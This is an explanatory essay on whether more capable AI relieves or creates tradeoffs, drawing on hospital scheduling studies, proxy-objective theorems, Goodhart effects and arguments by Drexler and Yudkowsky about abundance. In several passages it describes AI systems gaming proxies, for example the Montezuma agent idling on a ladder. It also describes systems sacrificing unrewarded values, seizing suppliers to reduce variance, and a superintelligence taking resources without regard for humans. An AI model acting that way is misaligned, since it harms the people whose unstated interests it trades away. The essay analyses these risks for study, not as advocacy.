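# Does More Capable AI Relieve Tradeoffs or Create New Ones?

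## Two things greater capability can do to a tradeoff

A tradeoff is a choice in which getting more of one valued thing means accepting less of another. Hospitals trade speed against care, power companies trade cost against pollution, and most people with jobs trade income against free time. More capable artificial intelligence (AI) affects all of these because it is better at finding plans and carrying them out, and how much of one thing we must give up to get more of another depends on which plans are available.

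Greater capability can relieve a tradeoff or create a new one, and one system can easily do both. A better system wastes less, so the same staff, money and hours yield more of everything. It can also do things that were impossible before, and some of those things use up goods that had been safe only because nobody had a way to trade them away.

### One treatment room

A hospital might use an AI system to draw up its schedule and score the system on patients seen per day. That score is the system's *proxy objective*, a measurable goal used in place of everything its users want. People care about the number of patients seen, staff rest and quality of care. The first is a *specified value* because the score includes it, and the other two are *omitted values* because the score leaves them out.

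Suppose a hospital treatment room is open for 400 minutes a day. Ten patients take 30 minutes each, staff breaks take 40 minutes, and the other 60 minutes are lost in gaps between appointments. A tighter schedule could use that hour for an eleventh patient and 30 more minutes of rest, with no loss to anyone. The hour is *slack*, the distance between the present outcome and the *frontier*. The frontier (in full, the Pareto frontier) is the set of outcomes at which no valued thing can increase without reducing another. Once the gaps are gone, the room is on the frontier. All 400 minutes go to treatment or breaks, so each further patient takes 30 minutes from staff breaks. The *exchange rate* is how much of a specified value the hospital gains for each unit of an omitted value it gives up, which here is one patient per 30 minutes of rest.

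A system that counts only patients scores best by scheduling thirteen of them with ten minutes of rest, even though it could schedule eleven with 70 minutes. If the law guarantees a 30-minute break, the system can schedule at most twelve. A limit of this kind, whether it comes from law, physics or design, is a *floor*.

A system can also become more capable by gaining a wider *action space*, the set of things it is able to do. Suppose the scheduler can now rewrite shift rules and shorten handovers, the minutes in which one nurse tells the next what to know about a patient. If it cuts handover from 5 of each patient's 30 minutes to 1, fifteen patients fit when no break law applies, again with ten minutes of rest. The objective never included handovers, but they were safe while the scheduler could not change them. The change is progress if the four minutes removed were small talk, because the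 frontier has then moved outward with no loss of care. But if the nurse used that time to mention a penicillin allergy, the hospital has fit in two more patients by making care worse.

Nurses' rest and patient care are also linked. About a third of shift-working nurses acknowledge making fatigue-related clinical errors over a six-month period, according to *Data‐Driven Scheduling Strategies to Minimize Fatigue in Rotating Night‐Shift Nurses*.

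A scheduler built on real hospital data produced a similar mixture on a smaller scale. Pham, Gachet and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing endoscopic procedure backlog by improving efficiency*, worked with the endoscopy units of the McGill University Health Center in Montreal. The units give every patient a 30-minute slot, although recorded procedures lasted from 2 to 85 minutes. The team trained a model to predict each procedure's length and passed the predictions to an optimizer. The optimizer's objective is the number of patients booked minus a penalty for overdue days, with no term for the staff. The team then simulated eight days in two rooms.

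| Schedule | Patients booked | Mean delay (days) | Overtime (minutes per room per day) | Idle time (minutes per room per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 30-minute slots | 203 | 18.1 | 13 | 24 |
| Predicted lengths, simple booking rule | 204 | 18.1 | 15 | 15 |
| Predicted lengths, full optimizer | 211 | 16.4 | 20 | 10 |

The full optimizer booked eight more patients and cut the mean delay by almost two days. It also added 113 minutes of overtime, or about 14 for each extra patient. Some of the idle time that looked like waste had presumably been absorbing procedures that ran long.

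A larger simulation in the same work, with a waiting list of 1,000, shows a less obvious tradeoff. The optimizer booked 826 patients, compared with 780 under the flat schedule, but bookings in the two most urgent classes fell from 354 to 292. The flat schedule took patients in order of priority, while the optimizer counts every patient equally and urgency affects its score only through the due date. The lateness penalty applies only to patients who get an appointment, so leaving a long-overdue patient off the schedule hurts the score less than one might expect. The urgent patients who did get appointments benefited, because they were less overdue on average. These results are all from simulation, and Pham and colleagues call for validation in a working clinic.

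### Weak and strong optimizers

An optimizer is any process that searches for the plan with the highest score. A weak optimizer rarely reaches the frontier. Well inside the frontier, many changes that raise the score also help other things or leave them unchanged, as when the scheduler fills an empty slot. Such changes eventually run out. In the invented room, this happens after the twelfth patient, and after that the only way to raise the score is to take minutes from someone.

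Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. (Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) They describe each possible behavior by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a many-sided solid. The proxy reward and the true reward are two directions in that space. An optimizer that starts inside the solid moves in the proxy direction, and the true reward also rises as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the optimizer reaches a face of the solid, it can no longer go straight, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each new face. The risk that a turn lowers the true reward grows as optimization continues, and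 is smaller if the proxy was close to the true reward to begin with.

They tested this in simulated worlds made of grids, trees and random networks, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, so the fall is common, though most experiments in this setting didn't show it. The figure is hard to apply to real objectives, which aren't drawn at random. Even without a fall, an experiment may end with much less true reward than a better objective would have produced.

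### The optimistic and the worried position

The optimist can start from a small piece of mathematics, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out in spite of its title. Let Π₁ be the set of plans available before a system improves and Π₂ the set available afterwards, and suppose Π₂ contains everything in Π₁. Write V(π) for the expected value of a plan π. Then

best V(π) over Π₂ ≥ best V(π) over Π₁.

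If the old options keep their values and stay as easy to use, new options cannot make the best attainable outcome worse, because they can be ignored. Most institutions also operate well inside the frontier, so broad gains look like the normal case. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* studied 263 clinicians in six US health systems who used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. After 30 days, burnout among those in ambulatory clinics had fallen from 51.9% to 38.8%, while attention to patients and access to urgent care had improved. This was a before-and-after comparison over a single month, but simultaneous improvements are what we would expect from using up slack. An optimist can add that a richer society can more easily afford to protect whatever an objective leaves out.

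The inequality's weakness is that it protects only what V measures, such as the number of patients. In the invented room, the best score rose from thirteen to fifteen, consistent with the inequality, but the handovers got worse as a result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* itself notes that the inequality doesn't show that a trained system will use its new options well.

Writers on AI risk still quote a short statement of the worried position by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell (2014), *Of myths and moonshine*, was a response to Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published on Edge.org. Lanier argued that talk of machines taking over distracts from the real problem, which is devices that can do harm whoever or whatever controls them. Russell considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its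 objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. He compared it to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

"Often" is the right word because an omitted variable moves only if moving it helps the score. The objective also omits the color of the hospital's walls, but a scheduler won't change it because repainting doesn't help admit patients. Breaks are at risk because they compete with patients for the same time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) later proved a theorem about this kind of competition. When an omitted variable does compete, the objective doesn't limit how much of it can be given up for a small gain in the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates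 this with a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way, and it might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage.

There are two replies to Russell. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* agrees that maximizing something without limit is dangerous, but suggests that a limited target may be safer. A factory system that should make 15 widgets, rather than as many as possible, seems to have little reason to disturb anything else. The essay then identifies a problem with this suggestion. If the score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, its expected value is −variance(v) − (mean(v) − 15)². Hitting the target on average makes the second term zero, but the system can still raise its expected score by reducing random variation to abnormally low levels. That could mean seizing control of suppliers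 or of anyone who might interfere.

*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme settings are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The objection has some merit, but less than it seems, because uncertainty gives an optimizer a reason to keep a margin around its own score but no reason to keep one around staff overtime if overtime isn't in the score.

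Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the most forceful recent version of the worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study systems with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not how the system brought them about. They accept the optimist's main premise that most of the promise of very capable AI lies in such objectives, because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with such an objective produces catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people value. Random or simple behavior is safe under the same conditions. For example, a coding agent that acted haphazardly at an electricity company would struggle to get one change accepted, but a highly capable one could reshape the grid to raise its score.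 They also show that limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable outcomes. The proof does not establish how well its conditions describe systems in actual use.

### Better than what?

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether total value rises, whether each value rises, and whether the result is better than what the same capability could have achieved while protecting the omitted values.

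A change can raise total value without raising every value, as a reform at Yiwu Central Hospital in China illustrates. The hospital introduced a flexible rota for 30 operating-room nurses and a points-based pay system, without any AI. Ding (2024), in *An examination of the usefulness of a quantitative appraisal method*, reports that annual operations rose from 4,533 to 4,920, the error rate fell from 1.65% to 0.93%, and nurses became more satisfied with how the hospital appraised their work. Most people would say that total value rose. Yet annual overtime rose from 225 hours to 476, and compensatory rest fell from 225 hours to 166, so not every value rose. The average working day appeared to shorten, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the study covers only one hospital, and the rota and pay changed together, it is hard to know what caused these results.

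Neither answer settles whether the hospital could have done better with the same means, because that requires a comparison with a schedule nobody ran. *A Goal Programming Model for Nurse Shift Scheduling Incorporating Flexible Constraints* (Demircioğlu and Mutlu, 2026) provides part of such a comparison. Its model for a 22-room operating department in Türkiye included rest among the goals. The model limited nurses to two night shifts a week, eliminated switches from a night shift straight to a day shift, and removed every rest-period violation Demircioğlu and Mutlu had identified. The paper compares these schedules with rotas drawn up by hand, so it shows that rest improves when the objective includes it, but not what the department would have gained in operations from a scheduler that ignored rest.

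The choice of baseline alone can change whether an outcome counts as an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell distinguish an outcome that is better than the starting point from the best possible outcome, and point out that guaranteeing the former doesn't establish how large the gain will be. Amodei and colleagues add another possible baseline, which is what would have happened if the system had done very little. If a hospital's waiting list would otherwise grow, a scheduler that holds it steady is an improvement over that baseline, though not over the starting point.

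All this suggests an order for judging a case:

1. List what people care about, and mark which items the proxy objective rewards.
2. Estimate the slack. While plenty remains, omitted values can share in the gains, though it is worth checking that they do.
3. Look for additions to the action space, and ask which omitted values each one makes available to trade.
4. For every value exposed in this way, find the exchange rate and the floor.
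5. Compare these expectations with how trained systems have behaved in tests and in use.
6. Add up the total, then look at each value separately, and finally set the result beside what the same system could have done with the omitted values protected.

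## Working out what an incomplete objective will give up

How far a strong optimizer reduces a value omitted from its objective depends on how much the reduction improves the objective and how low the value can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalized this in a small mathematical model. In much of the later theory, researchers either extend the model or dispute its assumptions.

### Where omitted values end up

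The model describes the state of the world with L numbers, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call attributes. Each one measures something people care about, such as patients treated or minutes of rest, and people always prefer more of it to less. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The function C rises whenever any attribute rises, and a state with C above zero would need more resources than are available. Each attribute i also has a floor, bᵢ.

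The designers can't list all L attributes they care about, so they give the system a proxy objective that rewards only J of them. The system then changes the world step by step. The model doesn't specify the route, but it assumes that every state along the way is feasible and that the proxy score eventually rises as high as it can.

Theorem 1 shows that if a system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. Suppose instead that the system has settled but an omitted attribute, say rest, is still above its floor. Cutting rest slightly would leave the proxy score unchanged, because rest isn't part of it, and would free some resources, because C rises with every attribute. Using those resources to increase a rewarded attribute, such as patients, would raise the score, so the system hadn't reached the highest score.

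This result may be harmless. If rest matters very little, the best schedule might include none either. We can use Theorem 1 to predict the levels of omitted attributes, but not whether anyone will regret the result.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 is about regret. For any level of true utility u, however low, fully optimizing the proxy eventually pushes true utility down to u or below if two conditions hold.

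One condition is compactness. For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means a region that includes its own edge and doesn't stretch to infinity. If the condition holds, moving far enough in any direction, such as by repeatedly trading one attribute for another, leads to a state that is infeasible or has utility below u.

The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh whatever the system gains in exchange.

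The proof repeats the small cut from Theorem 1. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least u. If an omitted attribute in that state is above its floor, we can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one. The new state is feasible and scores higher than every feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A system that fully optimizes the proxy will therefore also end up below u.

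Ordinary assumptions can produce compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility from a little more of it, divided by the cost of that extra amount. Compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows, given some technical assumptions (for example, that each attribute adds to utility and cost separately). This is the familiar pattern in which the hundredth unit of something is worth less than the first, or costs more.

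Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of all four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. The feed starts out chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and well-being. As the system optimizes, true utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly, ending below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

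The best state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that maximizes revenue plus engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The loss of about 5.9 is substantial but limited, unlike the loss in Theorem 2, which would require lower floors.

Neth turns this into a general objection in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Theorem 2 describes what would happen if some floor were low enough, but real floors might not be. In Neth's example, two features, x and y, have floors at zero and share a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Fully optimizing the proxy leads to a point near (4.25, 0). True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2).

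Neth also argues that compactness rules out too much. It fails for any utility function with a lower limit, yet a world in which things can only get so bad can still suffer from a bad proxy. Neth replaces compactness with two simpler conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** every best possible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. If so, full optimization of the proxy can't reach the best outcome.
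- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. If so, full optimization of the proxy leaves people worse off than they are now.

Actual Balance is the more useful of these for judging real cases, because people can often say whether they would accept losing a particular thing entirely. A university department might gladly publish twice as many papers that are each slightly less important, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing the important ones.

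### Letting the frontier move

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, C stays fixed, so the frontier never moves. A better optimizer can get closer to the frontier but can't push it outward or gain a new kind of action. We expect capable AI to do both. We invented the numbers that follow to extend the model, and none of them come from the papers.

Suppose an objective specifies one value, p, and omits another, k, and neither can fall below zero. They share a budget, p² + k² ≤ R², so the frontier is a quarter circle of radius R. True value is p + k. R represents one kind of capability, the ability to get more from the same resources.

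Let R be 10 and start the world at (3, 4), for a total of 7. There is a lot of slack, so a system can double both values by moving to (6, 8). The total is then 14, close to the maximum of 14.1. A system that fully optimizes p continues to (10, 0), where the total is only 10. k falls fastest at the end, where raising p from 9.9 to 10 reduces k from 1.4 to 0.

Now let R be 20. Full optimization gives (20, 0), so the total is 20, higher than any total possible before. The optimist is right about the total, but k is still zero. The best possible total with the same resources is now 28.3, so the amount people miss out on has doubled from 4.1 to 8.3.

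Abundance can change whether Actual Balance holds. Suppose people start at (6, 8), for a total of 14. When R is 10, losing all of k leaves them with at most 10, so Actual Balance holds. When R is 20, losing all of k can leave them with 20, so it no longer holds. Greater capability has made the optimizer helpful instead of harmful, even though it treats k no better than before.

This depends on being able to make up for lost k with more p. Suppose true value is p times k instead. The state (6, 8) is then worth 48, while full optimization gives R times zero, which is zero however large R is. Some real pairs of values are probably closer to a product than a sum. For example, a diagnosis that is never correct is worth little, however fast it is.

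### When a new action appears

With R back at 10, the earlier sum can be extended with a third value, m, which stands at 8. The objective omits m as well, but the system cannot affect m. Full optimization gives (10, 0, 8), for a total of 18.

Then the system gains an action that turns each unit of m into half a unit of p, on top of what the budget allows. The optimizer converts all 8 units and ends at (14, 0, 0), so the total falls from 18 to 14. R must grow from 10 to 14 to bring the total back to 18, and m would still be 0.

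| Situation | p | k | m | Total | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 10, starting point | 3 | 4 | – | 7 | 14.1 |
| R = 10, after using up the slack | 6 | 8 | – | 14 | 14.1 |
| R = 10, full optimization of p | 10 | 0 | – | 10 | 14.1 |
| R = 20, full optimization of p | 20 | 0 | – | 20 | 28.3 |
| R = 10, m out of reach | 10 | 0 | 8 | 18 | 22.1 |
| R = 10, m convertible | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 22.1 |
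| R = 14, m convertible | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 27.8 |

The problem is that the optimizer will give up m for any gain in p, however small, because any extra p raises its score. People who value p and m equally would give up a unit of m only for more than one unit of p. If each unit of m had produced two units of p, the total would have risen from 18 to 26, and many people would have called the new action progress.

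A system that maximized the true value would have left m alone, since a trade at one half loses value. Its best total stays at 22.1 whether or not the new action exists. This is the inequality from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* at work: extra options can't hurt a maximizer of the true objective. Under a proxy there is no such guarantee. Write true value as T = P + O, where P is the part the proxy rewards and O is the part it omits. Let x₁ be the outcome the system chooses from the old options and x₂ the outcome it chooses once there are more. Then

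T(x₂) − T(x₁) = [P(x₂) − P(x₁)] + [O(x₂) − O(x₁)].

The first bracket is never negative, because the system could still choose x₁. The second can be positive or negative. In the example, they are +4 and −8.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) likewise splits the reward for language models into the reward used in training and a missing part. It proves that a policy can be optimal for the training reward yet strictly worse than another policy when the two parts are added together. In one of its cases, the missing part is the reward for following instructions. This result is weaker than showing that total value falls, since a model that falls short of the best policy may still be better than its predecessor.

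New options can also be good enough to justify using a system whose values differ from ours. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call the set of acts available to an agent its *reach*. In one example, Alice is offered one of three boxes with uncertain payoffs, while Bob is offered one of five, the same three plus two that never lose money. They share beliefs and values, and both open a box only when its average payoff isn't negative. On average, Alice gains about 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9. Alice could pay Bob a fee of 1 to act for her and still come out ahead, even though Bob wants the fee and she would rather not pay it. She would do better even by delegating to someone who wants to harm her, if his worst option were better for her than her own best one.

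According to the paper, reach can also make things much worse if it includes much worse options. The paper also proves that handing over *every* kind of decision requires nearly perfect agreement on values, even if the agent is better informed. Its framework assumes that both sides are ideally rational, which neither people nor language models are, but the contrast is plausible. Giving an imperfect system a known set of good options is much easier to justify than giving it whatever options it can find.

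### Testing the assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that reducing an omitted value always frees resources for a rewarded one. But sometimes the omitted value helps produce the rewarded one. If exhausted nurses treat fewer patients, a scheduler that counts only patients treated still has a reason to let the nurses rest.

In the invented example, suppose p can never be more than twice k. When R is 10, p can reach at most about 8.9, which takes about 4.5 of k. When R is 20, both figures double. The objective still omits k, but k now grows with capability. So it matters a great deal where two values depend on each other. An omitted value gets some protection if the system needs it to produce the other, but if the dependence is that people need both in order to benefit, as in the product, having more of one can't make up for losing the other.

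That protection lasts only as long as treating patients depends on rested nurses. If a better system finds a way to treat patients without them, the limit on p disappears and k falls to zero. The protection may also be much weaker than people want, since the scheduler keeps only the rest that increases the number of patients treated.

The theorems also assume that the system optimizes completely, but real systems stop early, make mistakes or fail to find the best plan. In the example with R at 10, a system that stops at p = 9 leaves k at about 4.4. Neth points out that Theorem 1 describes only the long run and doesn't indicate how long it takes to get there. Experiments are needed to find out how close trained systems come to optimizing completely.

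Goldilocks' Law, a 2026 finding by Marklund and colleagues, concerns this kind of incomplete optimization. It says that a suitably limited system can still be valuable. They compare a system with an uninformed baseline, such as an untrained neural network, and penalize the system for straying from that baseline. Under a mild condition, even a very small amount of information about what people want is enough to build a proxy that, with a suitable penalty, beats the baseline. The result shows that such a proxy and penalty exist, but not how to find them. It is also unwise to rely on optimization being incomplete by accident, because optimizing more completely is one of the main things a more capable system does.

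The theorems also assume a fixed objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, people can avoid the loss by revising the proxy as the system runs or by preventing changes to what the proxy omits.

### Objectives that leave nothing out

An objective can include every value and still lead to an outcome people dislike. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that reward every attribute people care about but may weigh those attributes differently from how people do. They prove that any point on the frontier, however little people like it, scores highest on some proxy of this kind.

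Their example is a restaurant run by an AI agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and which has accurate data on both. If the objective weights the two incorrectly, the agent can end up serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all. A smaller error does less damage. On the quarter circle with R = 10, suppose people's true value is 2p + k but the proxy is p + 2k. The system ends at about (4.5, 8.9), which gives people 17.9 out of a possible 22.4.

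Such a proxy does at least bring the system to the frontier, so nothing is wasted. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist and can't say how likely training is to produce one. Their work is still a good reason to check a system's exchange rates as well as its list of values.

Another reason for optimism is that a proxy is safe to maximize if it is close to the true value on every available outcome. If the two never differ by more than ε, the proxy can underrate the best outcome by at most ε and overrate the chosen one by at most ε, so maximizing the proxy loses at most 2ε of true value. Serious harm requires a large error, but an error on one outcome is enough. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. An agent values three settings exactly as people do but gives the highest value to the fourth,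 in which two trains crash.

This is also why new actions are risky even when an objective has a good record. In the invented example, leaving out m did no harm at first, because m was 8 in every outcome and couldn't affect which was best. The omission mattered only once the conversion became possible, so testing the proxy on the old options could not have exposed the problem.

Other researchers have studied how often a strong optimizer picks outcomes with large errors. If a score is the true goal plus an error, and extreme errors are very rare, the top scorers are mostly good. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme successes, selecting a smaller fraction of the top scorers first stops helping and then does harm, because more of those selected are the candidates with the largest errors. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's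 law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the usual simplifying assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They found that this doesn't change the kind of effect when extreme values of both are rare, but they also constructed a case with frequent extreme errors in which over-optimization occurs. It is hard to know which case describes a given AI system, because the errors that matter are in outcomes nobody has seen yet.

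### Treating means as ends

An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something that people want only as a means. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that learns from her choices could easily confuse the two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight mistake of this kind can be disastrous.

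Their example has three states. In the *common* state the system gets no reward, and each attempt to leave has a small chance ε of success. If it succeeds, it reaches the *means* state, which gives a reward of −1 for every step spent there. From there it can either stay or move on to the *goal*, which gives a large reward M and sends the system back to the common state. People want the system to keep going around this loop.

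Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1 in 100. Going around the loop earns about 0.97 per step on average, because the system spends most of its time waiting in the common state. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it pays 5 for each step in the means state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Under this proxy, the loop earns about 1.03 per step and staying in the means state earns 5, so the system stays there forever. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible.

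The theorem covers any proxy that mixes the true reward with the value of where each state leads. If that value has a fixed share of the mix, however small, maximizing the proxy gives the worst possible result once M is large enough and ε is small enough. Standard methods for learning rewards from human choices can produce this mixture because they typically assume that people judge only what happens in the snippets of behavior they compare, when people also judge where each snippet leads.

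Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove the disaster only for this three-state world, and they expect their definition of the mixture to be too strict for real learned rewards. But they identify two features that make it possible: high rewards that the system can't collect often, and useful but unrewarding steps that it can repeat easily. An earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had both features. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but its learned reward gave credit for getting close, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

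## Testing whether abundance protects what is left out

In the quarter-circle example, doubling the system's resources raised the total but left the omitted value at zero. People who expect abundance to protect such values usually picture a different situation, in which several parties soon have far more than they started with and would be foolish to fight over how to divide it. Whether a powerful AI system would behave like one of those parties depends on what it values and on whether anyone can resist it.

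### What the companies promise

Leaders of the biggest AI companies now describe abundance as the purpose of their work. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, wants to make advanced AI "abundant, affordable, safe, useful" and easy enough for everyone to benefit from. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects "radical abundance" after a turbulent transition of about a decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Fortune*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said on a World Economic Forum podcast that AI will help cure cancer, but also spoke of "immense and grave risks".

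Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gives the most concrete account in the company's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). She defines abundance as intelligence that keeps getting more capable, more affordable and more valuable to its users. Her main example is that OpenAI had just cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, so the same money bought five times as much. She adds that another model helped engineers cut the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20%.

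This is good evidence that skilled work is getting cheaper, which relieves tradeoffs wherever it is scarce. But lower prices don't determine who receives the gains, or whether the gains serve values that no customer pays for. Some optimists accept this. Altman and Pachocki write that a good future won't happen automatically, because a transformative technology can concentrate power as well as spread it. When Elon Musk predicted a future in which money no longer matters, the investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would be true in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance", as Lichtenberg reported in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026).

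### Dividing a much larger total

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, offers a reason to think that abundance itself could improve the politics. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk in London, he argued that the prospect of enormous growth makes fighting over shares a bad bet. He developed the argument in a later essay of the same title.

He starts with two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Then he lets the stock grow and measures how well off each party is by the logarithm of what it holds. On this scale every doubling counts the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

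Drexler makes the case with diagrams, but it can also be made with numbers. Suppose each party starts with half of the total, which then grows by a factor of G. If gains are measured with the natural logarithm (ln), a party that takes half of the new total gains ln(G). A party that takes 90% gets 1.8 times as much, so it gains ln(1.8G).

Trying to take 90% may start a fight. If losing the fight leaves a party where it began, with a gain of zero, and q is the chance of losing, then the attempt is worthwhile only if

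(1 − q) × ln(1.8G) > ln(G).

The highest risk worth taking is therefore 1 − ln(G)/ln(1.8G).

| Growth in the total | Gain from taking half | Gain from taking 90% | Gain to a party that gets 10% | Highest risk worth taking for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 59% |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 times | 13.8 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 4% |

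When the total grows by half, a party should be willing to fight for the larger share even if it will probably lose, but when the total grows a thousandfold, it should fight only if it is at least 92% sure of winning. A 10% share leaves the weaker party much worse off than at the start if the total grows by half, but 200 times richer if it grows a thousandfold.

However, the benefit of greed doesn't shrink, since taking 90% is worth 0.59 more than taking half in every row of the table. The amount a greedy party puts at risk grows instead. Drexler calls this "greed brings risk", and his argument depends on that risk, because a party that could take everything safely would gain by doing so at any level of abundance.

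### How much depends on the fight

The results depend heavily on what happens to the loser. If the loser gets 10% of the enlarged total instead of going back to where it began, the highest risk worth taking is about 27%. This holds whether the total grows by half or by a factor of a million, because winning and losing both improve by the same amount. So, in this model, growth encourages peace only if fighting endangers the growth. That is plausible for a war between major powers, and Drexler gives global destruction as an example of what a conflict could lead to. It is less plausible for a company that slowly gains an advantage over its customers, since the economy will keep growing whoever wins.

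Diminishing returns matter too. If each party valued every extra unit equally, it would accept up to a 71% chance of losing a fight at 1.5 times growth and up to 44% at 1,000 times, and no amount of further growth would noticeably lower that limit.

Drexler says that the parties must also face something close to a single decision about a very large expansion, and must understand the prospect in advance. At 3.5% a year, roughly the usual rate of world economic growth, a 50% increase takes about 12 years and a thousandfold increase takes about 200. A thousandfold increase equals about 17 successive increases of 50%. If the parties treat each of those as a separate contest, starting from equal holdings every time, the 59% figure applies every time, never the 8% one. AI could speed up growth enough to fit the whole expansion within one planning horizon, but it could also lead to a rapid series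 of smaller contests.

Drexler himself raises several further difficulties:

- **Status.** Some people want to have more than others, and growth can't give everyone that. He thinks great wealth softens the problem, because the existing ratios between rich and poor could continue while everyone lives well. In the talk, he imagined billionaires who build starships while the world's poor have only orbital spacecraft.
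- **Power over others.** He calls this motive "problematic". Nobody can expand the supply of it, since one person's power over another is the other's lack of it.
- **Security.** Resources can pay for weapons, so a party may fear a rival's growth even when its own holdings are growing. He believes that good defensive technology could keep unequal parties safe from one another, but he leaves the details to further work.
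- **The logarithm.** Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would probably care much more about getting a second $100,000 than about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million. The logarithm treats the two as equal.

The last point helps his case, because it suggests that people would be satisfied more easily than the model predicts. But he is describing a person's own consumption. A government that measures itself against a rival may never be satisfied. An AI system may have no diminishing returns, like the hospital scheduler in the invented treatment room example, which gave the thirteenth patient as much weight as the first.

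### A small share of the Sun

Drexler considers parties that can make trouble for each other, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers what happens when one side can't. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he addresses a claim he attributes to people who want faster AI development. They say that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would leave Earth alone because the solar system contains so much else.

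Yudkowsky agrees that Earth's share of the Sun's output is tiny. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disk with a radius of 6.4 million meters at a distance of 150 billion meters, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that output, or roughly one part in two billion. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and lose only that fraction of the energy.

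Yudkowsky then applies the same fraction to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at $170 billion. The result is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but Yudkowsky's point is that whether he would do so depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

He adds that if a superintelligence did care about people, it wouldn't need a large solar system to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone. Abundance doesn't decide what happens to people, whether or not a superintelligence cares about them.

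The argument is sound for a system that gives people no weight and can always use a little more energy. It is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes on a larger scale. Its weak points are its assumptions. Yudkowsky defends the one about energy at some length, arguing that a superintelligence wouldn't take a few gigawatts and stop.

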